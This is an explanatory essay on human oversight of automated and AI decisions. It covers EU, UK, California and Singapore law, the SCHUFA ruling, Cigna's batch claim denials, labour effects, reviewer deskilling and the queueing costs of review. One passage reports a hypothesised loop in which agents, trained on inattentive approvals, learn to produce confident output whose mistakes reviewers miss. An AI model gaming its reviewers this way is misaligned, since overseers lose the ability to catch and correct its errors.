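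Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

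Article 22 makes three exceptions to its limit on automation. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

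Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund to a customer in the EU without involving the clerk. It is debatable whether losing $94 affects the customer significantly, since the GDPR's examples of significant effects are refused credit applications and online recruitment. But if consumer law entitles her to the money, the refusal arguably has a legal effect. The shop could reply that the automated decision was necessary to carry out the sale, though it would struggle to show this if its clerks handled refunds by hand last year.

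Article 22 doesn't define how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. Guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 gives a partial answer. A token gesture isn't enough, and someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. By that standard, 500 decisions that a clerk approves without reading are still solely automated.

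### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

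If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the lender didn't know how the score was worked out.

The CJEU found that all three conditions of Article 22 were met. The term "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The calculation also affected OQ significantly since, according to the German court, banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

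The court treated the decision as made before any bank employee was involved, so it did not have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at the application. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a signature after the outcome is already settled.

The judgment's reach is unclear. It concerned an agency, a bank and an applicant, and the court was worried about a gap in protection between the two companies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read it more broadly, to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's output, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise.

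Under this broader reading, courts could not reliably measure dependence by how often people follow the machine, because a careful clerk and one who never looks can have the same approval rate. They would need other evidence, such as whether the clerk checked the receipt or phoned the customer.

The judgment didn't outlaw credit scoring either. The CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. Article 22 is still in force and has not changed since the judgment. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but legislators were still negotiating them in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

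### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Its oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, including many of those used in education, credit scoring and public services. The Act doesn't list refunds as a high-risk use, so these duties probably don't apply to the shop.

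Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy including the 2026 amendments).

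None of this requires her to approve each output, so she could be on the loop. Article 14 requires people in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement.

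The deployer's duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them in, or specifies what the deployer should do | Follows the instructions and organises the work |
| Reviewers | Makes it possible for them to understand, override and stop the system | Appoints people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
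| Automation bias | Enables reviewers to stay aware of it | Has no explicit duty |
| Problems in use | Receives reports from the deployer | Monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use if necessary |
| Records | Designs the system to keep logs | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| People affected | Has no matching duty here | Tells them that the system makes or assists decisions about them |

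These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Omnibus also softened a duty on ordinary companies like the shop, which previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently literate in it and now have to take measures to support that literacy.

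Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act is partly wrong to put the duty to counter automation bias on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, the training and the consequences of disagreeing with the machine. A provider could formally meet its duty by displaying a warning about over-reliance, while the deployer gives each reviewer far more cases than she can read. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to appoint competent and well-supported people should also oblige deployers to counter automation bias. That reading is plausible, but a court might not adopt it.

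They also identify a gap in the high-risk category. A provider can judge that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway the person making it. If the provider gets this judgement wrong, the system escapes the rules that mention automation bias.

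Laux and Ruschemeier point out that complying with Articles 14 and 26 doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. A company might give its reviewers good training, a clear interface and a working override button, and the reviewers might still approve everything.

The AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were (*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, reproduced by RGPD). The explanation may help them complain, but nobody has to reconsider their case. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement also covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can rely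 on Article 86 before December 2027.

### The UK, California and Singapore

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to *Article 22A*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, respond, contest them and get a human to intervene. It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

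California's privacy regulator has written perhaps the most usable definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the rules treat the system as replacing human judgement. The rules cover significant decisions about loans, housing, jobs, healthcare and similar matters. Companies that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. They generally have to let people opt out, but can avoid this by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

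In September 2026, California also adopted a law against firing workers on the decision of an AI system alone. The effect of such a law depends heavily on what counts as "alone". If a manager can satisfy it by signing the decision without reading it, an employer can comply without changing anything that matters to the worker.

Singapore relies on guidance for its banks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), their supervisor, urges financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. MAS also has a framework for how institutions can authorise and record agents' actions and escalate them to people. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, who argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk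 each human checkpoint controls. That is a better test than whether a checkpoint exists, though MAS may not enforce it in those terms.

### A doctor who signs denials in seconds

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a hard case for all these rules in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to find claims whose diagnosis wasn't on its list of accepted diagnoses for the test or treatment. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

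Cigna disputed this account. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal class action in California, patients allege that the company denied claims without the individual medical review it owed them. In 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go forward, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

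At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each of just 3,000 claims, or 1% of the total, they would have used all of that time. If the reported figures are right, the doctors had time to read the patient's medical file for very few of the claims.

The best defence of such a process is that it requires no medical judgement. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing two codes may settle the claim, and a doctor who reads the file may have nothing to add. But somebody has to read the file to notice that a diagnosis code is wrong, or that an unusual patient needs a test the policy doesn't cover for that diagnosis. If the insurer is sure that nobody needs to read it, the doctor's signature serves no medical purpose.

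Suppose that an insurer worked this way under each of the following rules.

| Rule | What the insurer would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | A competent person with authority considered all the relevant data | Fails |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Human involvement was meaningful | Fails |
| California's privacy rules | The reviewer analysed the output and other relevant information | Fails |
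| California's 2025 law on health insurers | A clinician considered the patient's history before finding care medically unnecessary | Fails |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider made it possible to understand and override the system | May pass |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer chose competent, trained people with authority and support | Passes on competence, doubtful on support |
| Right to reconsideration | A patient who objects can get a person to look again | Depends on the appeals process |

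A medical degree and an override button generally satisfy rules about what a doctor can do as a reviewer, but they are not enough to satisfy rules about what she actually did.

Several of these rules might not apply to a real insurer. California's privacy rules largely exclude medical information that other privacy laws cover. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but doesn't clearly include claims, and a program that only compares codes may not count as AI under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, not only AI.

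Even if the insurer failed the GDPR's test, its denials could be lawful under an exception. But because claims contain health data, its contract with the patient alone would not be enough. Article 22 would require her explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

### What would prove that somebody reviewed the case

In the EU, the insurer would have to produce much of the evidence itself. As the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case, a company that processes personal data must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. An insurer without records would therefore struggle to show compliance even if its doctors had read every file.

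Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps are more useful for disproving review than for proving it. A doctor who decides after 1.2 seconds cannot have read the medical file, but one who decides after four minutes may have left it open while she answered an email.

Other records would help to fill the gap:

- **What the reviewer saw.** A log of the documents she opened shows whether she had more to go on than the machine's conclusion.
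- **Her workload.** Fifty seconds for a refund may be enough if she had ten that day, and less convincing if she had 500.
- **Her changes, with reasons.** These show that she could and did disagree.
- **Results from planted errors and blind rechecks.** These measure whether she catches mistakes, which no record of an ordinary case can do.
- **Instructions and targets.** These show whether she was really free to disagree.

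The last item can make all the others ineffective. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. In both cases the reviewers had authority on paper, but their managers' instructions might show that they had none in practice.

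Laux and Ruschemeier explain that experts usually need to examine many decisions to detect automation bias, and that in some cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In their example, a hiring system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who lets this stand may have trusted the machine too much, or she may have reasoned sensibly that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

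Even good records can be deleted before they are needed. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but a patient may take longer than that to sue. The minimum applies to logs that the system generates automatically, which may not include what the reviewer opened or why she agreed. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies must be able to show how they use, monitor and log each system, and that many assume this is the vendor's job.

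### Whether oversight laws do more harm than good

Proof of review is useful only if review can work. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people often can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors or correcting its bias. Because the policies are written as if people can, they also make it easier for governments to adopt systems that they should have rejected. An official can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and the vendor and the agency can blame that person when something goes wrong.

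One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's first claim suggests. People do better than the machine on some tasks, and in Michigan, the fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong less than half as often as the others. This weakens any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't justify a policy that assigns a person to review an algorithm's output without checking whether people do that task well.

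Another reply is that governments may keep a flawed algorithm and remove only the person, which could be worse. This is a fair worry about repealing oversight laws, but Green proposes replacing them with *institutional* oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that people can perform the oversight it has planned. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the proposal before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a promising alternative to the AI Act's approach.

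Green's critique also applies less strongly to a right to reconsideration. A reviewer who checks every case is looking for rare errors that nobody has pointed out. But when a customer complains that the agent misread the date on his receipt, the clerk knows where to look and may learn information the agent didn't have. However, this right helps only people who complain.

Green's demand for evidence seems right, and most of it would suit private companies too. The shop could plant errors among its refund requests to see whether the clerk catches them before claiming that the clerk protects customers. Democratic approval is harder to apply to companies, since no legislature will vote on the shop's refund agent. An organization could also keep citing a successful test done with alert reviewers and a light workload long after conditions had changed, so the evidence would need renewing.

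Laux and Ruschemeier propose a milder version of the same idea. They say the gold standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect European lawmakers to have little interest in something so expensive. They would accept technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, possibly with a checklist that psychologists have verified.

The EDPS largely agrees with Green on the facts. In a report that doesn't claim to interpret the law, it rejects using human oversight as a safety net for defective systems. The report describes experiments in hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. They were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first. When reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says companies should presume that the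 decision is automated and design their safeguards accordingly. The insurer could then no longer use its doctors' signatures to justify weaker safeguards.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Elish adds that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, which is what many oversight roles require.

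In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS reports that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that US crash investigators found that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

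She could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had chosen a role that required a person to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened, and it knew or should have known how badly people do this. Elish's idea is most useful here for asking how much responsibility each party bears. It doesn't imply that the nearest person is always innocent.

Regulators mostly hold the organisation responsible. The GDPR's duties fall on the company that decides how and why to process personal data. The AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the Act imposes a duty on the individual reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a provider's failure to counter automation bias could lead to a substantial fine, and that the provider's role in oversight may make it jointly responsible with the deployer under the GDPR. In many legal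 systems, an employer is also liable to outsiders for its employees' carelessness at work. If the clerk approved the $940 refund, the shop would initially bear the $846 loss.

Reviewers are more exposed elsewhere. Prosecutors can single out an individual, as they did in Arizona. A doctor who signs a denial has professional duties, and a medical board could ask why she signed a judgement she hadn't made. An employer that pays for a mistake can still dismiss the reviewer who missed it, without admitting that it gave her no time to check.

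Records can also protect the clerk. A log with only "approved by" and her name makes her look like the cause of the $940 refund. The shop would find it much harder to blame her alone if the log also showed that she had 500 requests that day, less than a minute for each, and a screen that left out the lamp's price.

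## How human review differs from replacing human labour

Keeping a human in the loop of a task doesn't guarantee that the people who used to do it keep their jobs, though it is a common reassurance about AI. If a clerk needs 30 minutes to handle a refund by hand, 500 requests a day would keep about thirty people busy, whereas the shop now has one clerk in the loop.

### Three ways to divide a task

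- **Replacement**: the machine does the task without a person.
- **Assistance**: a person does the task with the machine's help.
- **Review**: the machine does the task, and a person decides whether the result stands.

If a shop's software tells customers where their parcels are and no clerk is involved, it has replaced people at that task. If the software finds the order record and a clerk decides on the refund, it assists her. If the software decides on the refund and the clerk approves or rejects that decision, she is reviewing its work.

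Assistance and review can look alike on screen. A clerk who works out a refund herself and then compares her figure with the AI system's is getting assistance. If she starts from the system's figure and looks for a reason to reject it, she is reviewing.

These terms describe tasks, and a job usually contains many tasks. In one morning, the same clerk might review refunds, write to a supplier with the software's help, and never hear about the parcel enquiries the software answers. How the shop divides these tasks doesn't determine how many clerks it employs. Assistance can reduce that number if each clerk can do twice as much, and replacement can leave it unchanged if the shop moves people to work it used to neglect.

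### What happens to the hours

Suppose a proper review takes three minutes. By hand, 500 refunds need 250 hours of work. With review, they need 25 hours, or about three people working eight-hour days. Labour on refunds falls by 90%, although a person still approves every case. (With only one clerk it falls by about 97%, but she has less than a third of the time that a proper review takes.)

Requiring a person to review every refund doesn't mean the shop needs all its staff. The requirement does set a minimum amount of human work, since 500 proper reviews at three minutes each take 25 hours however good the agent becomes. But that minimum holds only if people review properly. At the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, 500 approvals would take ten minutes.

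Higher demand can offset the loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that more productive workers can mean more or fewer jobs, depending partly on how much more people buy when the work gets cheaper. To need 250 hours again, the shop would have to receive 5,000 refund requests a day. That is unlikely, because making refunds cheaper to process doesn't increase the number of broken lamps. Demand for translation or software could grow more.

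New tasks can also take up some of the saved time. If the shop began phoning 150 customers a day about damaged goods, at 40 minutes each, that would add 100 hours a day, and the total would be half of what it was before the shop used the agent.

But the new work may go to different people, because those who lose work may lack the skills it requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on freelancers that found demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%.

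### People behind a service sold as automatic

Some services need more human work than their customers realise. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to track what shoppers pick up, so they can leave without stopping at a till. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said its staff label video to improve the system and check only the small minority of visits in which the software can't confidently identify what somebody took.

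People do some of the work in both accounts, but a person is in the loop for a sale only if they decide what is in the basket before Amazon charges for it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many sales require that step.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs people to help its cars in confusing situations. The company says that they respond to requests from the car and don't drive it remotely. In February 2026 its chief safety officer told US senators that some of them work in the Philippines. If the car waits for a response, this is escalation, and a person is in the loop for that moment. For the rest of the trip, the software has replaced the driver. One helper can also serve many cars, so a taxi service can rely on hidden labour and still need much less labour overall.

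Hidden labour also makes it harder to judge the software. A buyer who knows only that a service is accurate can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from the company's staff. If the company later stops using those staff, the service's past accuracy is no longer a reliable guide to its performance.

### Companies that cut staff and hired again

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a chatbot, then reversed the cuts within weeks. Calls to the bank had increased, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

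The payments company Klarna also promoted a chatbot as a substitute for hundreds of agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*), and the company began hiring people again. It moved from replacement to escalation, keeping the chatbot for routine enquiries and giving people the complicated ones. This doesn't imply that Klarna needs as many people as before.

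Ford's case differs from those of these companies, though it is sometimes listed with them. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI quality-control tools fell short. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford never said all 350 had lost their jobs to AI. A spokesperson credited the company's quality gains to both AI and its engineers' expertise, according to Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*.

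IBTimes UK also describes a Robert Half survey of 2,000 US hiring managers, 32% of whom said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Of that group, 38% (about one in eight of all the managers) said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. Robert Half is a staffing firm, so it benefits if employers believe they need people. The 32% is the share of managers who had seen at least one reversal, not the share of job cuts that companies reversed.

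### Young workers, AI and remote work

A company can also reduce its workforce by hiring fewer people, which attracts less attention than redundancies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for signs of this in monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% across the sample.

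Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, since those in exposed jobs weren't leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before.

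Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of requests to its model Claude to separate assistance from replacement. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they mostly used it to complement their own work. But a request to Claude doesn't show whether the person checked the answer, so "automation" here covers both replacement and review.

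Remote work may also have contributed to the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many studies have confused the effects of AI with those of working from home, because the same occupations are exposed to both. Remote work makes new employees harder to supervise and can slow their learning, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people. Using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, they found that each kind of exposure, taken alone, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

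Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. They compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall in the most exposed occupations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
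| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Remote work accounts for little of the shortfall here, and it doesn't readily explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate. Both studies can still be right, because one measures the junior share of new hires up to 2025 and the other measures how many young Americans had jobs in June 2026.

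Education makes much more difference, but it is unclear why. Jobs for graduates may have become scarcer for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They don't present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect.

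Other research points to remote work, which Federal Reserve researchers found could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (reported in Fortune, 2026). A study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (described by Temple University, 2026). We can't subtract either result from the 19%, because they measure different things over different periods. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects from AI. AI may well have caused part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

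### Who does the new checking

Review can also move work from one person to another. A programmer may save an hour by having an agent write a change, while the colleague who reviews it spends an extra hour understanding it.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries with code review experience. Of these, 77.8% reported having more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Of 128 usable answers to an open question about uneven effort, 43% described strain or frustration at work that others had passed on to them. One respondent complained of being treated as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

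Many reviewers now try to pass some of this work back by asking for tests, an explanation of the change, and a named person who will maintain it. Passing the project's automated tests often isn't enough. For a change meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, but only 19.7% said so of an AI-written one. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the true difference may be smaller. It seems reasonable that the agent's user should check its work first, because that person knows what the change was supposed to do.

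Rahman and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated changes receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen.

The survey relies on people's own accounts, and many respondents came from projects already known to receive changes from agents. It is better evidence of who feels the burden than of how many hours it takes. It also can't show whether teams as a whole save time.

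### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes a problem with leaving people to supervise machines. Designers automate the work because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, yet the operator has had less practice than someone who does everything by hand.

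Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators intervene so rarely. She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills from manual work that their successors won't have. The same could happen at the shop. Today's clerk may recognise a forged receipt because she has handled thousands of real ones, an ability that someone who has only ever approved the agent's decisions may lack.

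Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. A reviewer who has lost skill or attention approves output that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, the agent learns to produce more such output, and its mistakes become harder to notice. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and haven't measured it.

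The best-known test of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

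The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But the study wasn't randomised, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies (with and without AI) compared with 795 in the first, so haste or tiredness could explain some of the decline. The study was also too short to show whether the decline lasted.

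The colonoscopy study also measured how well doctors work alone, which isn't quite the same as how well they review. The two are close in colonoscopy, because a doctor has to find a growth unaided to catch one the AI missed. They differ more at the shop, where a clerk needs no experience of manual refunds to see that $940 is too much to refund on a $94 lamp. Loss of skill therefore matters most for errors that only an experienced person would recognise.

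*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a newer experiment from Anthropic, tested whether people acquire the skill at all. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of a code reviewer's job. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster. Within that group, those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write everything. The experiment was a randomised trial, so it is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it covered a single short session and didn't test whether experts lose skills they already have.

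Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The first point explains why reviewing is harder than searching, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their practical advice is stronger because it doesn't depend on how fast skills fade. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers test reviewers with planted errors.

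### Where the next reviewers come from

An experienced reviewer can keep up her skills by practising, but a beginner has to acquire them first. In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India writes that companies often start by automating junior work, where credit analysts and claims specialists used to develop judgement by having others correct their mistakes. The companies still need experienced people to oversee the AI, but they have removed the way people gained that experience.

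The job market gives some reason for concern, whatever the cause of the gap among young workers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US advertisements for entry-level jobs were down 7.5% in May 2026 from a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were up 14.7%. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that in South Korea, leading technology companies have halted open recruitment of junior engineers and entry-level posts made up only 4.4% of advertised IT jobs. However, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research that found no distinct decline in junior hiring after the arrival of language models.

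Each company also has a reason to let others train beginners. Lambert and Schindler describe a field experiment in which Pallais found that hiring an inexperienced worker reveals the worker's ability, and that other employers can use this information. The first employer bears the risk, but the worker can take the benefit elsewhere. Companies therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best for everyone. If AI also does the work that used to cover part of a beginner's wages, companies have even less incentive to hire them.

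Juniors who do get hired may learn less from their reviewers. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 27.7% of the 195 substantive answers about communication described a blunter tone and less teaching when the code came from AI. Several reviewers said they no longer wrote long explanations for people who seemed to be forwarding AI output. A beginner who relies on an agent may therefore miss the practice of writing the code and the feedback on it.

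The KPMG partner recommends periods of hands-on work, shadow reviews alongside the AI, and practice cases with planted errors. The shop could set aside 25 of its 500 daily requests for trainees to handle by hand. At 30 minutes each, those would take 12.5 hours, and reviewing the other 475 would take a little under 24. The total of about 36 hours would still be 85% less than the original 250, though an experienced clerk would also need time to correct the trainees' work. If the trainees decided before seeing the agent's answer, the shop could also compare the two to learn about the agent's errors.

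## What human review costs in time, throughput and money

One of the shop's clerks needs about three minutes to review a refund properly, but the customer may wait hours for the answer. The clerk's time and the customer's wait are separate costs, and a shop that cuts one can easily raise the other. Review has at least four costs:

- *Working time*: the minutes that the reviewer spends on the case.
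- *Waiting*: the time that the case spends in a queue before anybody looks at it.
- *Interruption*: the other work that people have to put down and pick up again, either to review a case or because they are waiting for an answer.
- *Late decisions*: the harm that happens because the right answer came too late.

Reviewers' working time is the easiest to count because it appears on the payroll. The harm from late decisions varies most from case to case. A refund that arrives an hour late does little harm, but if a bank's AI agent has to wait an hour for approval before it blocks a stolen card, the thief can keep spending.

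### Why waits grow sharply near full capacity

A clerk who takes three minutes per request can complete 20 an hour. If 18 arrive in an average hour, she has six minutes to spare, and it might seem that nobody would wait long. But in the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to decision is half an hour:

average time in hours = 1 / (20 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average time from request to decision |
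|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours |
| 20 or more | 100% | No stable limit |

Waits grow like this because requests arrive unevenly. The clerk can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one, so when a backlog forms, she can clear it only with her spare capacity. When 15 requests arrive an hour, she can clear a backlog of ten in about two hours. At 19 an hour it takes her about ten hours, and another busy spell will probably come before she finishes. At 20 she has no spare capacity, and the queue tends to keep growing.

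The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary a good deal around their average. It also assumes that one clerk takes cases in order without a break, that no customer gives up waiting, and that the queue has had time to settle.

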